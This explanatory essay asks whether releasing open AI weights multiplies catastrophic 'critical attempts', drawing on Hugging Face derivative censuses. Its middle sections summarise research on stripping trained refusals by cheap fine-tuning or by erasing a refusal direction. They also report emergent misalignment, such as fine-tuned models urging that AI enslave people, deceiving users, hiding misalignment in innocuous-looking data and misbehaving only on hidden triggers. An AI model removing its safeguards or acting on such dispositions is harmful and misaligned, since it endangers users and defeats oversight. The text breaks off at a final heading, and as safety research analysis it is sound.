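# Open-weight AI release and the number of critical attempts it makes possible

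## What open-weight release is and why it might multiply critical attempts

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and the largest models have a trillion or more of them. Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all released models this way. A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or a partner, and outsiders can only send it requests. Open weights let researchers study the inside of a model, let firms and hospitals keep sensitive data on their own premises, and let small organisations use a system they could never afford to build. But some writers on catastrophic AI risk conclude that each release multiplies the attempts at running dangerous AI, and that any one of those attempts might be impossible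 to correct.

### From weights to agents

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and a weight is the strength of one connection. Training sets the weights by feeding the network examples and, when the output is wrong, using an algorithm to adjust them slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and takes weeks or months. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

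Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, and it costs far less than the original training. Fine-tuning a general model on radiological images, for example, makes it better at radiology. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and bans on offending accounts. Only the trained refusals are included when somebody downloads the weights. Because the model learned these refusals through training, further training can remove them.

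Most developers who publish a model's weights don't publish its training data or training code, so specialists call such models "open-weight" rather than "open source". People who download the weights can change the model but can't repeat the training that produced it.

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To get it to do things, people build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools (such as a web browser or a command line), a memory, and a loop in which each step's result feeds into the next. A model running in a scaffold is an agent when it pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Scaffolds are ordinary software, and people other than the model's developer can write them. So a developer who publishes a model's weights does not determine what kind of agent they will be used in.

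### What the developer can still do

If a developer finds out that people are using its model to write malicious software, its options depend heavily on whether the weights are public.

| Response | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | The developer blocks harmful requests and answers on its own servers | Anyone running the model can switch the filter off |
| Monitor | The developer can search the traffic for patterns of abuse | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
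| Ban | The developer closes the offender's account | The offender needs no account |
| Patch | The developer replaces the model for every user at once | Each holder of a copy decides whether to update |
| Withdraw | The developer ends the service | Existing copies go on working |

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers keep some operational control over a model until the public can download its weights, and then lose it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper,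 O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

Attackers can also prompt many closed models into giving harmful answers, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that customers can override the refusals of some hosted models through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. Even after a large model is published, not everyone can run it. In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues distinguish release from access, meaning the hardware, skill and money it takes to use what a developer has released. They calculated that running DeepSeek v3, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, on one's own hardware took eight top-end chips costing at least $256,000 in total. But people can rent such chips by the hour, and some small models derived from DeepSeek's work run on a personal computer.

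### The critical attempt

Engineers normally learn from failure. When a rocket explodes, they work out why and fix the next one. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argued that this method stops working above a certain level of AI capability. His examples include a system that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that could design self-replicating machinery and pay an unwitting person to combine the first ingredients. If such a system had the wrong goals, it could kill everyone. People can gather evidence from weaker systems beforehand, but if the first attempt with a sufficiently capable system fails, there may be nobody left to try again.

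A critical attempt is running an AI system capable enough that its failure could be catastrophic and leave no chance to correct the mistake. The critical threshold is the level of capability above which running a system counts as a critical attempt. An attempt may go well, but Yudkowsky argues that the builders have to get it right without having practised on such a system, and that one success is not enough, because other developers will reach the same capability a couple of years after the leader and face the same test. If every attempt carries some chance of failure, more attempts mean a greater chance that one of them fails.

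The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged a year ago, on evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems of that time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. It also noted progress in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously.

A person could also misuse a system whose goals are fine by aiming it at mass harm. Making the system more obedient to its user would not help, since the user intends the harm. Dario Amodei, who heads the closed-model developer Anthropic, worries most about biological misuse. He thinks a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic-level virus, while defending against one would take years at best.

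Not all misuse is critical in the strict sense. A wave of AI-assisted break-ins could cost billions of dollars and still leave everyone able to respond. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that criminal misuse will mostly give warning through small disasters that governments react to, whereas an AI system planning a takeover would hide until it was ready. His one exception is bioterrorism, which is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack might happen before a very large one became possible.

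### The argument over openness in 2015 and 2016

The worry that making AI openly available could help bad actors predates today's open-weight models. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted many AIs rather than few, and that OpenAI would make whatever it developed freely available. Levy asked whether this could also empower a villain. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs working to stop the occasional bad actor would be safer than one AI far more powerful than everything else.

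*Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) argues that the person to worry about is the careless developer. The essay imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral would win if both had equally good researchers. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him a lead. Publication removes that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download the unfinished work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing. Openness therefore lets "the most careless person in the world" set the pace for everyone.

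Alexander said the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a hard takeoff, a jump from weak to superhuman AI too quick for anyone to adjust. The second is that powerful AI is difficult to control. When Google Maps directs a driver over a cliff, Google patches the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist the patch. Its makers therefore have to do the careful work while the system is still weak, and an open release shortens that period. Alexander agreed that if AI instead progressed slowly and stayed easy to control, openness would do some good by stopping any one owner from gathering too much power.

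The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and asked for counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that Alexander was worried that open research could help someone unscrupulous "with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" build an unsafe AI. Sutskever did not dispute this. He wrote that as AI came nearer, "it will make sense to start being less open", and that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the core of the exchange as evidence that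 Musk had never thought the mission required giving away the most advanced AI.

Alexander and Sutskever were writing about open research before anyone knew how much AI would depend on enormous training runs. Alexander has since said that the 2015 objection assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak, so that anyone with an open model could be a frontier laboratory. In the 2026 essay, he calls the actual situation less frightening because people can use an open-weight model but not improve on it. Sutskever had already pointed to the same limit in his remark about hardware.

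### The claim and a rival reading

In its present form the claim that release multiplies critical attempts rests on four premises.

1. Nobody can recall weights once they are public.
2. Many people will build on them.
3. The developer's safeguards will not hold in everything those people build.
4. Some of what they build will be capable enough to count as a critical attempt.

Almost nobody disputes that released weights cannot be recalled. In July 2026, after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems, a large part of the industry signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counted 235 companies among the signatories. Even the letter grants that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are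 hard to trace or reverse. The signatories argue that defenders need comparable models to keep up with attackers. Amodei declined to sign and doubts that defenders gain more than attackers do, but he opposes a ban and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The premises about builders and safeguards reinforce each other. According to Tse and colleagues, an ordinary user does not need the skill to remove a model's refusals, because a professional team can do it once and publish the modified model for others to download.

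An open release can lead to critical attempts only if the released model is already above the critical threshold or the people who build on it can push it over. A small model that writes mediocre poetry can be impossible to recall, widely copied and free of every safeguard without anyone having made a critical attempt. The claim that open release may multiply critical attempts concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, older open models and other existing tools already allow.

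On the rival reading, copies spread and people remove the model's refusals, but attempts don't multiply as a result. On this view, release only widens the set of people who could make an attempt, and many of them will lack the desire or the hardware. If the released model was above the threshold, its developer had already made a critical attempt by running it before publication. Alexander's estimate that the best closed models stay about six months ahead of the best open ones also supports this view, since the first systems to cross the threshold would then be closed.

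Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, co-wrote the framework and so has an interest in the answer, but it is fair to say that evidence is absent, since nobody has yet observed loss of control in either kind of model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes models that might enable acute misuse if their weights were open from models that might pose major risks however their developers deploy them.

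Someone who holds the multiplication view can answer that people downstream change the developer's system rather than just running it again. They retrain it, connect it to new tools, remove its restraints and often skip the tests, and a model that behaved well for its developer may not behave well after that. The two readings disagree mainly about whether each such change is a new critical attempt or only gives one more person the means to make one.

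## What downstream builders make from released weights

A derivative model is one built from another model's weights. Derivatives are cheap to make because anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of pre-training, the costly first stage of training, for free. On Hugging Face, the main public host of models, the most popular model families have tens of thousands of derivatives each. But many of these are the same model in another format, and others differ from their parent only on one narrow task, so there are far fewer distinct systems than derivatives.

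### Five kinds of derivative

In a full fine-tune, the builder continues training the model on new examples, and any of its weights can change. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning leaves the number of weights the same, so its cost relative to the original training is roughly the number of new tokens divided by the number of original ones. If a developer spent $100 million training a model on 15 trillion tokens, the computing for a fine-tune on 50 million tokens would cost about $330, although collecting good examples might cost much more. The result can behave very differently from the original model, as uncensored models do.

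Full fine-tuning needs a lot of memory because the training software has to keep several extra numbers for every weight it may change. A builder can avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on called an adapter. If W is a table of original weights and ΔW is the adapter's change to it, the altered model runs on W + ΔW. In the most popular kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), ΔW is the product of two much thinner tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million weights, while two 4,096 by 16 tables hold about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. The builder can publish the adapter as a small file that works only with the original weights, or add it to those weights and publish a complete model. On a narrow task, an adapter can often change behaviour about as much as a full fine-tune.

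The share of a model's file that changes is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Some builders start from 4-bit models, which store each weight as a short code and multiply each block of neighbouring weights by a shared scale. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) merged adapters for four tasks into separate copies of a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B by adjusting only the scales. All four copies kept the parent's codes in the adapted layers. A rival method changed 7.4 to 8.0% of the bytes that store the codes.

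Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token of ordinary text, as the original training did, but on a large new body of text such as court rulings or Korean web pages. It can change any weight and give the model knowledge that a short fine-tune would not. It is usually the most expensive of the five. For the same imaginary model, 150 billion tokens of continued pretraining would cost about $1 million, or 1% of the cost of the original training.

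A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually fine-tunes of the same model, without any training. In the simplest version, each new weight is an average, such as 0.25 times the weight in one model plus 0.75 times the matching weight in the other. According to *Model Merging* (2026), merging can be as simple as choosing these coefficients, and people can do it on consumer hardware. A merged model may combine the skills of its source models and may also do things that none of them did. When *Model Merging* appeared, merges made up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking.

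A quantized copy stores the parent's weights at lower precision, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. A model with a trillion weights then takes up about 500 gigabytes instead of 2,000. The builder doesn't have to train the model again and needs at most a small sample of text to choose the rounding well. Nearly every stored number changes, but the builder wants the copy to behave like its parent. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), which describes training an open coding model in stages and quantizing it again after each one, put the rounding error at about 0.1 to 0.3% per step. Errors of this size can still change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and coarser rounding does more damage, so a copy may not answer every question as its parent would.

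### What the censuses found

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can tag a model with its parent's name and the method they used to derive it. The researchers used these tags to draw family trees with arrows from each parent to its children.

Many of the trees are wide and shallow, with many direct children around one popular model, though some lineages run to nearly 40 generations. The tags linked 191,072 fine-tunes to a parent, and in 40,922 of these cases, about one in five, the parent was itself a fine-tune. Adapters and quantized copies have children far less often than fine-tunes do. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives across five generations. Its eighteen direct children were five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen,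 both fine-tunes, had children of their own, and the other 128 derivatives all descend from those two.

Laufer and colleagues compared what uploaders report about parent and child models, such as licence, languages and documentation, to see what passes down a lineage. They did not compare weights or test behaviour. By this measure, two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which suggests that builders tend to change models in the same direction. Children usually list fewer languages than their parents, with a drift towards English.

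Licences changed in about 15% of the parent-child pairs, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones, and sometimes against the parent's terms. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the licence and its limits on use, but Gemma derivatives that change licence most often move to one without such limits. A child's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have descriptions containing a phrase that shows software wrote some of the text. Someone who uses a fourth-generation model may therefore not know what its original developer tested or warned against.

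In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) weighted models by how often people downloaded them, using Hugging Face's logs of 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They paid annotators to trace the origins of 2,875 popular models that made up almost half of those downloads. Supervised fine-tunes, which learn from examples of correct answers, accounted for 21% of downloads in this sample, models with continued pretraining for 16%, and quantized copies for 4%. Models derived through two or more rounds accounted for 7%.

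Quantized models made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models in more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Merges, though very common on the leaderboard, made up only 1.3% of downloads in 2025.

Use is concentrated in a small share of models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Hugging Face had 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, and 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. More than 85% had fewer than 200 downloads in total. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study with nearly the same result, and another which found that developers concentrate on a new model for a while and then move on to the next one.

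### Counting the Qwen family

Alibaba's Qwen is now the most common starting point for derivatives. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, listed 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones each day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on the platform's autumn census. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000, which presumably includes derivatives on other hosts. Qwen itself is a family of more than 460 released models.

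The August figures allow a rough count of how many of these derivatives are distinct. Hugging Face hosts 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers, and Qwen's own developers published 54 of them. GGUF is only one of several such formats, and no census gives the total number of quantized copies in the Qwen family. As a crude proxy, thirteen of Granite's eighteen direct derivatives were quantized.

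| What remains | Files | Assumption behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| All listed Qwen derivatives | 151,448 | None: this is Hugging Face's count |
| After removing GGUF conversions | about 123,000 | The first figure includes every conversion |
| After removing all quantized copies | about 42,000 | Qwen has the same share of them as Granite's direct children |
| After also removing files with under 200 downloads | about 6,000 | Qwen fine-tunes are as unpopular as the average model |
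| After also removing narrow fine-tunes | fewer, by an unknown amount | Nobody has measured it |

The third and fourth numbers could easily be off by several times, because eighteen Granite models are a tiny sample and Qwen derivatives may be more popular than average. A file that nobody downloads can still hold an unusual model. Even so, the exercise shows that distinct models in regular use could plausibly be a few per cent of the files.

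Narrow fine-tunes would lower the number further. A Hugging Face listing from August 2026 includes an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B named after the knapsack problem, a puzzle about which items to pack within a weight limit. The adapter had 13 downloads. Such a model may differ from its parent on that puzzle and hardly at all elsewhere. Somebody would have to run the fine-tunes and compare their answers to find out how many change a model's behaviour more broadly.

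*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a simpler rule, counting only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluding copies in GGUF and MLX, a similar format for Apple computers. Spam still caused a spike in June 2024. Qwen still leads after this filtering, with 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, so reformatted copies alone don't explain its lead.

All these counts are also incomplete. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records will probably never upload the result, and neither will a criminal gang. Some people who do upload their models don't tag the parent. Software can partly make up for missing tags by comparing weights, but this doesn't help with models that their builders keep private. *Witness Overlap* (2026) works out which of two related models is the parent, using other members of the family as reference points. When only the child was quantized,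 it identified the parent correctly in 794 of 800 trials with one reference model and in all 65 pairs with every available reference. It could usually tell that a merged model was a descendant, but it did not identify which models had been merged.

### From files to runs

Download counts are a weak guide to how often people run a model. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small old model that hardly anyone uses. Lambert and Brand describe the opposite error, in which a company downloads a model once, copies it to its own servers and runs it on a large scale, but Hugging Face records only one download.

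Developers of open models rank differently by downloads than by recorded use. In February 2026 Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as the next eight major developers combined. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, DeepSeek led the open models in January with 31.1% of the text processed. Lambert and Brand argue that the available measures agree on the broad trends. Longpre and colleagues trust OpenRouter's data less, because the service offers a limited choice of models and attracts a particular set of users.

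Quantized copies are the clearest case in which counts of files, behaviours and runs differ. They add almost no new behaviour, so a count of distinct models should exclude them, but a count of runs should include them because they let more people run the model. The AI Wire reports that versions of models with up to roughly 2.8 trillion parameters now reach users through llama.cpp, a program that runs GGUF files. Scaffolds, by contrast, can add new behaviour without producing a derivative that a census could count. A builder can give unmodified weights new tools and a new goal and get an agent that acts in new ways.

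Very few of these runs come close to the critical threshold. According to Longpre and colleagues, the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, far fewer than the leading systems have. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those above 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire. One small model that converts sentences into numbers for search engines had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images.

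Few builders have the hardware to retrain large models, which are the ones that could matter here. But some do. According to The AI Wire, most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 build on Chinese models. A count of possible critical attempts would have to start with projects like these and private work on models of the same size.

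## How safeguards come off and what remains

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filters and monitoring around it, but the model keeps its trained refusals. Removing those requires changing the model itself, which researchers have done many times since 2023, usually for little money and with little loss of ability.

### Why trained refusals are shallow

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, and according to Casper and colleagues that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A model trained on thousands of chemistry texts has learned things that would help a poisoner. Safety training then teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but the chemistry knowledge stays in the weights, and the developer wants it there because students ask about chemistry too. The model could still give the dangerous answer, and undoing its learned refusals takes far less training than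 teaching it chemistry would.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned an open model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. They sent each model 330 requests in categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The table gives the share of answers with the worst possible grade, before and after fine-tuning.

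| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% to 50.0% | 1.8% to 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% to 80.0% | 1.8% to 91.8% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers | 0.3% to 16.1% | 5.5% to 31.8% |
| Dolly, another such set | 0.6% to 12.1% | 4.5% to 23.9% |

Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten examples to weaken its safeguards took only five updates to its weights. The same fine-tuning cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

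The harmless datasets matter more for ordinary derivatives, since most builders aren't trying to remove safeguards. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may partly forget its safety training while it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful works against refusing. Mixing examples of refusals into the new data helped only partly. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 250 of them lowered the Alpaca figure from 31.8% to 21.8%, still four times the original rate, and adding more made little further difference. Some of the fine-tunes on Hugging Face therefore probably, and unintentionally, refuse less than the models they were built from.

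A year later, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a mechanism that helps explain these results. A model's internal state at each point in a text is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern across that list that can be strong, weak or absent. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the researchers found one direction that controlled refusal. The model stopped refusing harmful instructions when they erased this direction and refused even harmless ones when they added it, which is good evidence that the direction causes refusals and doesn't just accompany them. A small permanent change to the weights had the same effect as erasing the direction. It took less effort than fine-tuning and had minimal effect on the model's other abilities.

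### What removal costs and what it leaves

According to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), by 2024 one team had removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 of computing. Another had made Llama 2 comply with nearly all the requests it used to refuse, using 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card.

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face to see what the public had done with such methods, and found 8,608 repositories up to September 2025 whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that somebody had weakened the model's safeguards. This count overstates the number of distinct models, as with the Qwen family, because more than half of the repositories contained GGUF files, and many of those were presumably conversions of other models on the list. The search terms also included "roleplay", which doesn't always mean that a model's refusals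 have been removed.

Sokhansanj tested only 20 of the modified models, along with five unmodified ones, on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The less serious prompts included some on matters that Chinese law restricts, such as threats to social stability, and unmodified models often answered those too. On prompts that asked for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost zero in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones. About 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense.

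In February 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues reported a larger test in *TamperBench*. They tampered with each of 21 open models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each way. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted only tampered models that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Under this condition, all 21 models reached at least 0.74, including five that other researchers had hardened. Well-meant fine-tuning on harmless data also raised scores on harmful requests, but by less.

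When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition about ability and looked only for the most harmful-seeming answers, one model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model will comply with any request but be little help with most of them. Removing safeguards carelessly can therefore ruin a model, and it takes some searching to find a setting that doesn't.

The 21 models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In preliminary tests on two larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93. Both scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families did under the same kind of tampering. These results show no sign that refusals become harder to remove as models grow, although Llama 3 70B is still far smaller than the largest open releases.

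People also remove refusals for legitimate reasons. Criminal courts have to translate and summarise descriptions of violent crimes, and a model that refuses violent content does this badly. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that an unmodified model sometimes left crucial details of an offence out of its summaries, while a version without refusals kept them. The modified model's scores on three tests of general ability moved by at most one point, but its score on a test of truthfulness fell by 7.1 points. It stopped refusing safe requests. It also complied with 55.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, up from 14.5%, though the other 44.5% still failed.

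The danger of an uncensored model depends on what it knew and could do before its safeguards were removed. Sokhansanj found no systematic link between a model's size and its willingness to comply, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. But *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that among Llama 3 models without safeguards, the larger ones have more dangerous capabilities. Without its refusals, a weak model is a willing but poor assistant, while a model above the critical threshold would give its user everything it can do.

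### Obedience and misalignment

Removing a model's refusals makes it more obedient to its user but doesn't give it aims of its own. It will write a phishing email if asked, but losing its refusals gives it no reason to add something harmful to a bread recipe. By contrast, a model that is misaligned in the sense that worries Yudkowsky does harmful things that neither its developer nor its user wants.

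Some fine-tuning does produce unwanted behaviour of this kind. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model went on to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked for its thoughts about AI and humans, for example, it said that AI should enslave people. About 20% of its answers to a set of such questions were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers also found this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, in an open Qwen model.

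"Emergent Misalignment" compared models trained on insecure code with models trained to stop refusing. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests but misbehaved in many other settings. The models trained not to refuse complied with harmful requests but did not show the broad misbehaviour. This comparison is the best evidence that uncensoring a model is different from misaligning it.

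Training on insecure code did not produce the broad misbehaviour when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, say for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. On their account, an assistant that slips flaws into a customer's program seems malicious, and the model learns to be malicious in general. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a related proposal that a general bad disposition is a more stable solution for training to reach than a bad habit confined to code.

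*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the disposition to a pattern already in the model before the harmful fine-tuning. Four unrelated kinds of bad training data drew on the same pattern. When the researchers blocked it throughout the fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had not had the harmful training, up to 45.4% of answers became misaligned. On this account, the fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already imitate.

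Open models vary a great deal in how strongly they react. In one experiment, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports, training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The broadest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate r before the training and r′ after it, their measure is

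Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, because it has moved halfway to the worst possible rate. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, Ministral 3 14B scored 0.565, Llama 3.3 70B 0.306 and Qwen3.8 27B 0.001. Models trained on good answers to the same questions scored close to zero, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the high scores. Average refusal rates changed by at most about six percentage points in either direction, which again suggests that broad misbehaviour does not depend on losing refusals.

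Deception rose in all eight models, though only barely in Qwen3.8. It rose considerably even in Gemma 4 31B, which otherwise hardly changed. Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose least.

The two newest models were the least affected, but it is too early to conclude that the problem is going away. The adapters that Domingues and colleagues trained did not change one of the main pathways through which Qwen3.8 combines information from different words, and a full fine-tune might have had more effect. Ministral, at the other end of the ranking, lost almost seven percentage points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes rather than signs of misalignment. The researchers ran each combination of model and dataset only once. They found no clear relation between misalignment and model size, whereas Betley and colleagues saw more misalignment in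 more capable models.

Giving misaligned answers in a test is also very different from planning to take over. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. A model that recommends murder to a bored spouse is alarming, but it is not hiding its intentions until it is strong enough to act. The experiments do show that a builder can make a model that behaved well for its developer behave badly, in ways the builder did not choose and may not notice.

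That could happen by accident. Other teams have produced the effect with subtly wrong advice on medicine, law and car maintenance, which a careless builder might collect without checking. But most of these experiments used synthetic data. When one team used wrong answers written by people, the model became misaligned but also rather incoherent, which a builder would be more likely to notice. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects increases the effect.

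Misalignment may also pass from one derivative to the next, because builders often train models on text that other models wrote. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure code, then had it produce sequences of numbers. They deleted every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. A builder who read through such data would find nothing wrong with it. Testing the finished model may not reveal the misalignment either. Betley and colleagues also made models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the request.

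These results bear on the dispute over whether each downstream change is a new critical attempt. If a model were above the critical threshold, removing its refusals would let more people misuse it, but there is little evidence that this would make the model more likely to act against its users. Training it on data that implies bad intent could do that, and the developer's experience with the original would then be weak evidence of how the new version behaves. Fine-tuning a model to carry out hacking attacks on request is probably more like removing its refusals, in that the danger would come mainly from the person using it. The training examples would show an assistant doing what the user asked, much like the security lessons that caused no broad misbehaviour.

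### Tricking a closed model

Safeguards often fail even while they are in place, so people can get harmful answers from closed models too. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot test in which almost a third of AI models' answers gave meaningful help to someone posing as a terrorist. The more help people can get from models with intact safeguards, the less risk is added by removing the safeguards.

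Tricking a closed model with a prompt takes more effort than using an uncensored model. The user needs a wording that gets past the closed model's training and any filters, and has to find another when the provider blocks the first. With an uncensored model the user can ask directly, and 47 of the 50 prompts in Sokhansanj's test were plain requests.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune closed models, which can remove refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls removal "far cheaper" when the weights are public. That is doubtful if it refers to computing costs, since Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. A closed provider can also inspect the training data, but this didn't stop Qi and colleagues in 2023. All 100 of their harmful examples passed OpenAI's checks. A separate set of ten examples with no harmful content passed every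 filter they tried and still removed most of the model's refusals.

The researchers told OpenAI about this before they published, so OpenAI could tighten its checks for every customer. The developer of an open model can only try to make the next release more resistant. Casper and colleagues expect this only to make removing the safeguards slower and more expensive, since enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model.

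Open and closed models differ most in the chance that misuse is noticed, because developers cannot see what people ask of models running on users' own machines. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reports that evidence of what people do with altered open models is largely anecdotal. In one case, somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Commercial hosts could watch for abuse, but they rarely offer altered models. Sokhansanj found one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025.

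How much these differences matter depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who wants a single dangerous answer only has to trick a closed model once, so open weights add little. But an attacker who runs an agent towards a harmful goal over thousands of steps has to get past a closed service's safeguards repeatedly without losing the account. With an uncensored open model, the attacker only needs the model to be capable enough.

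## Why released weights cannot be recalled

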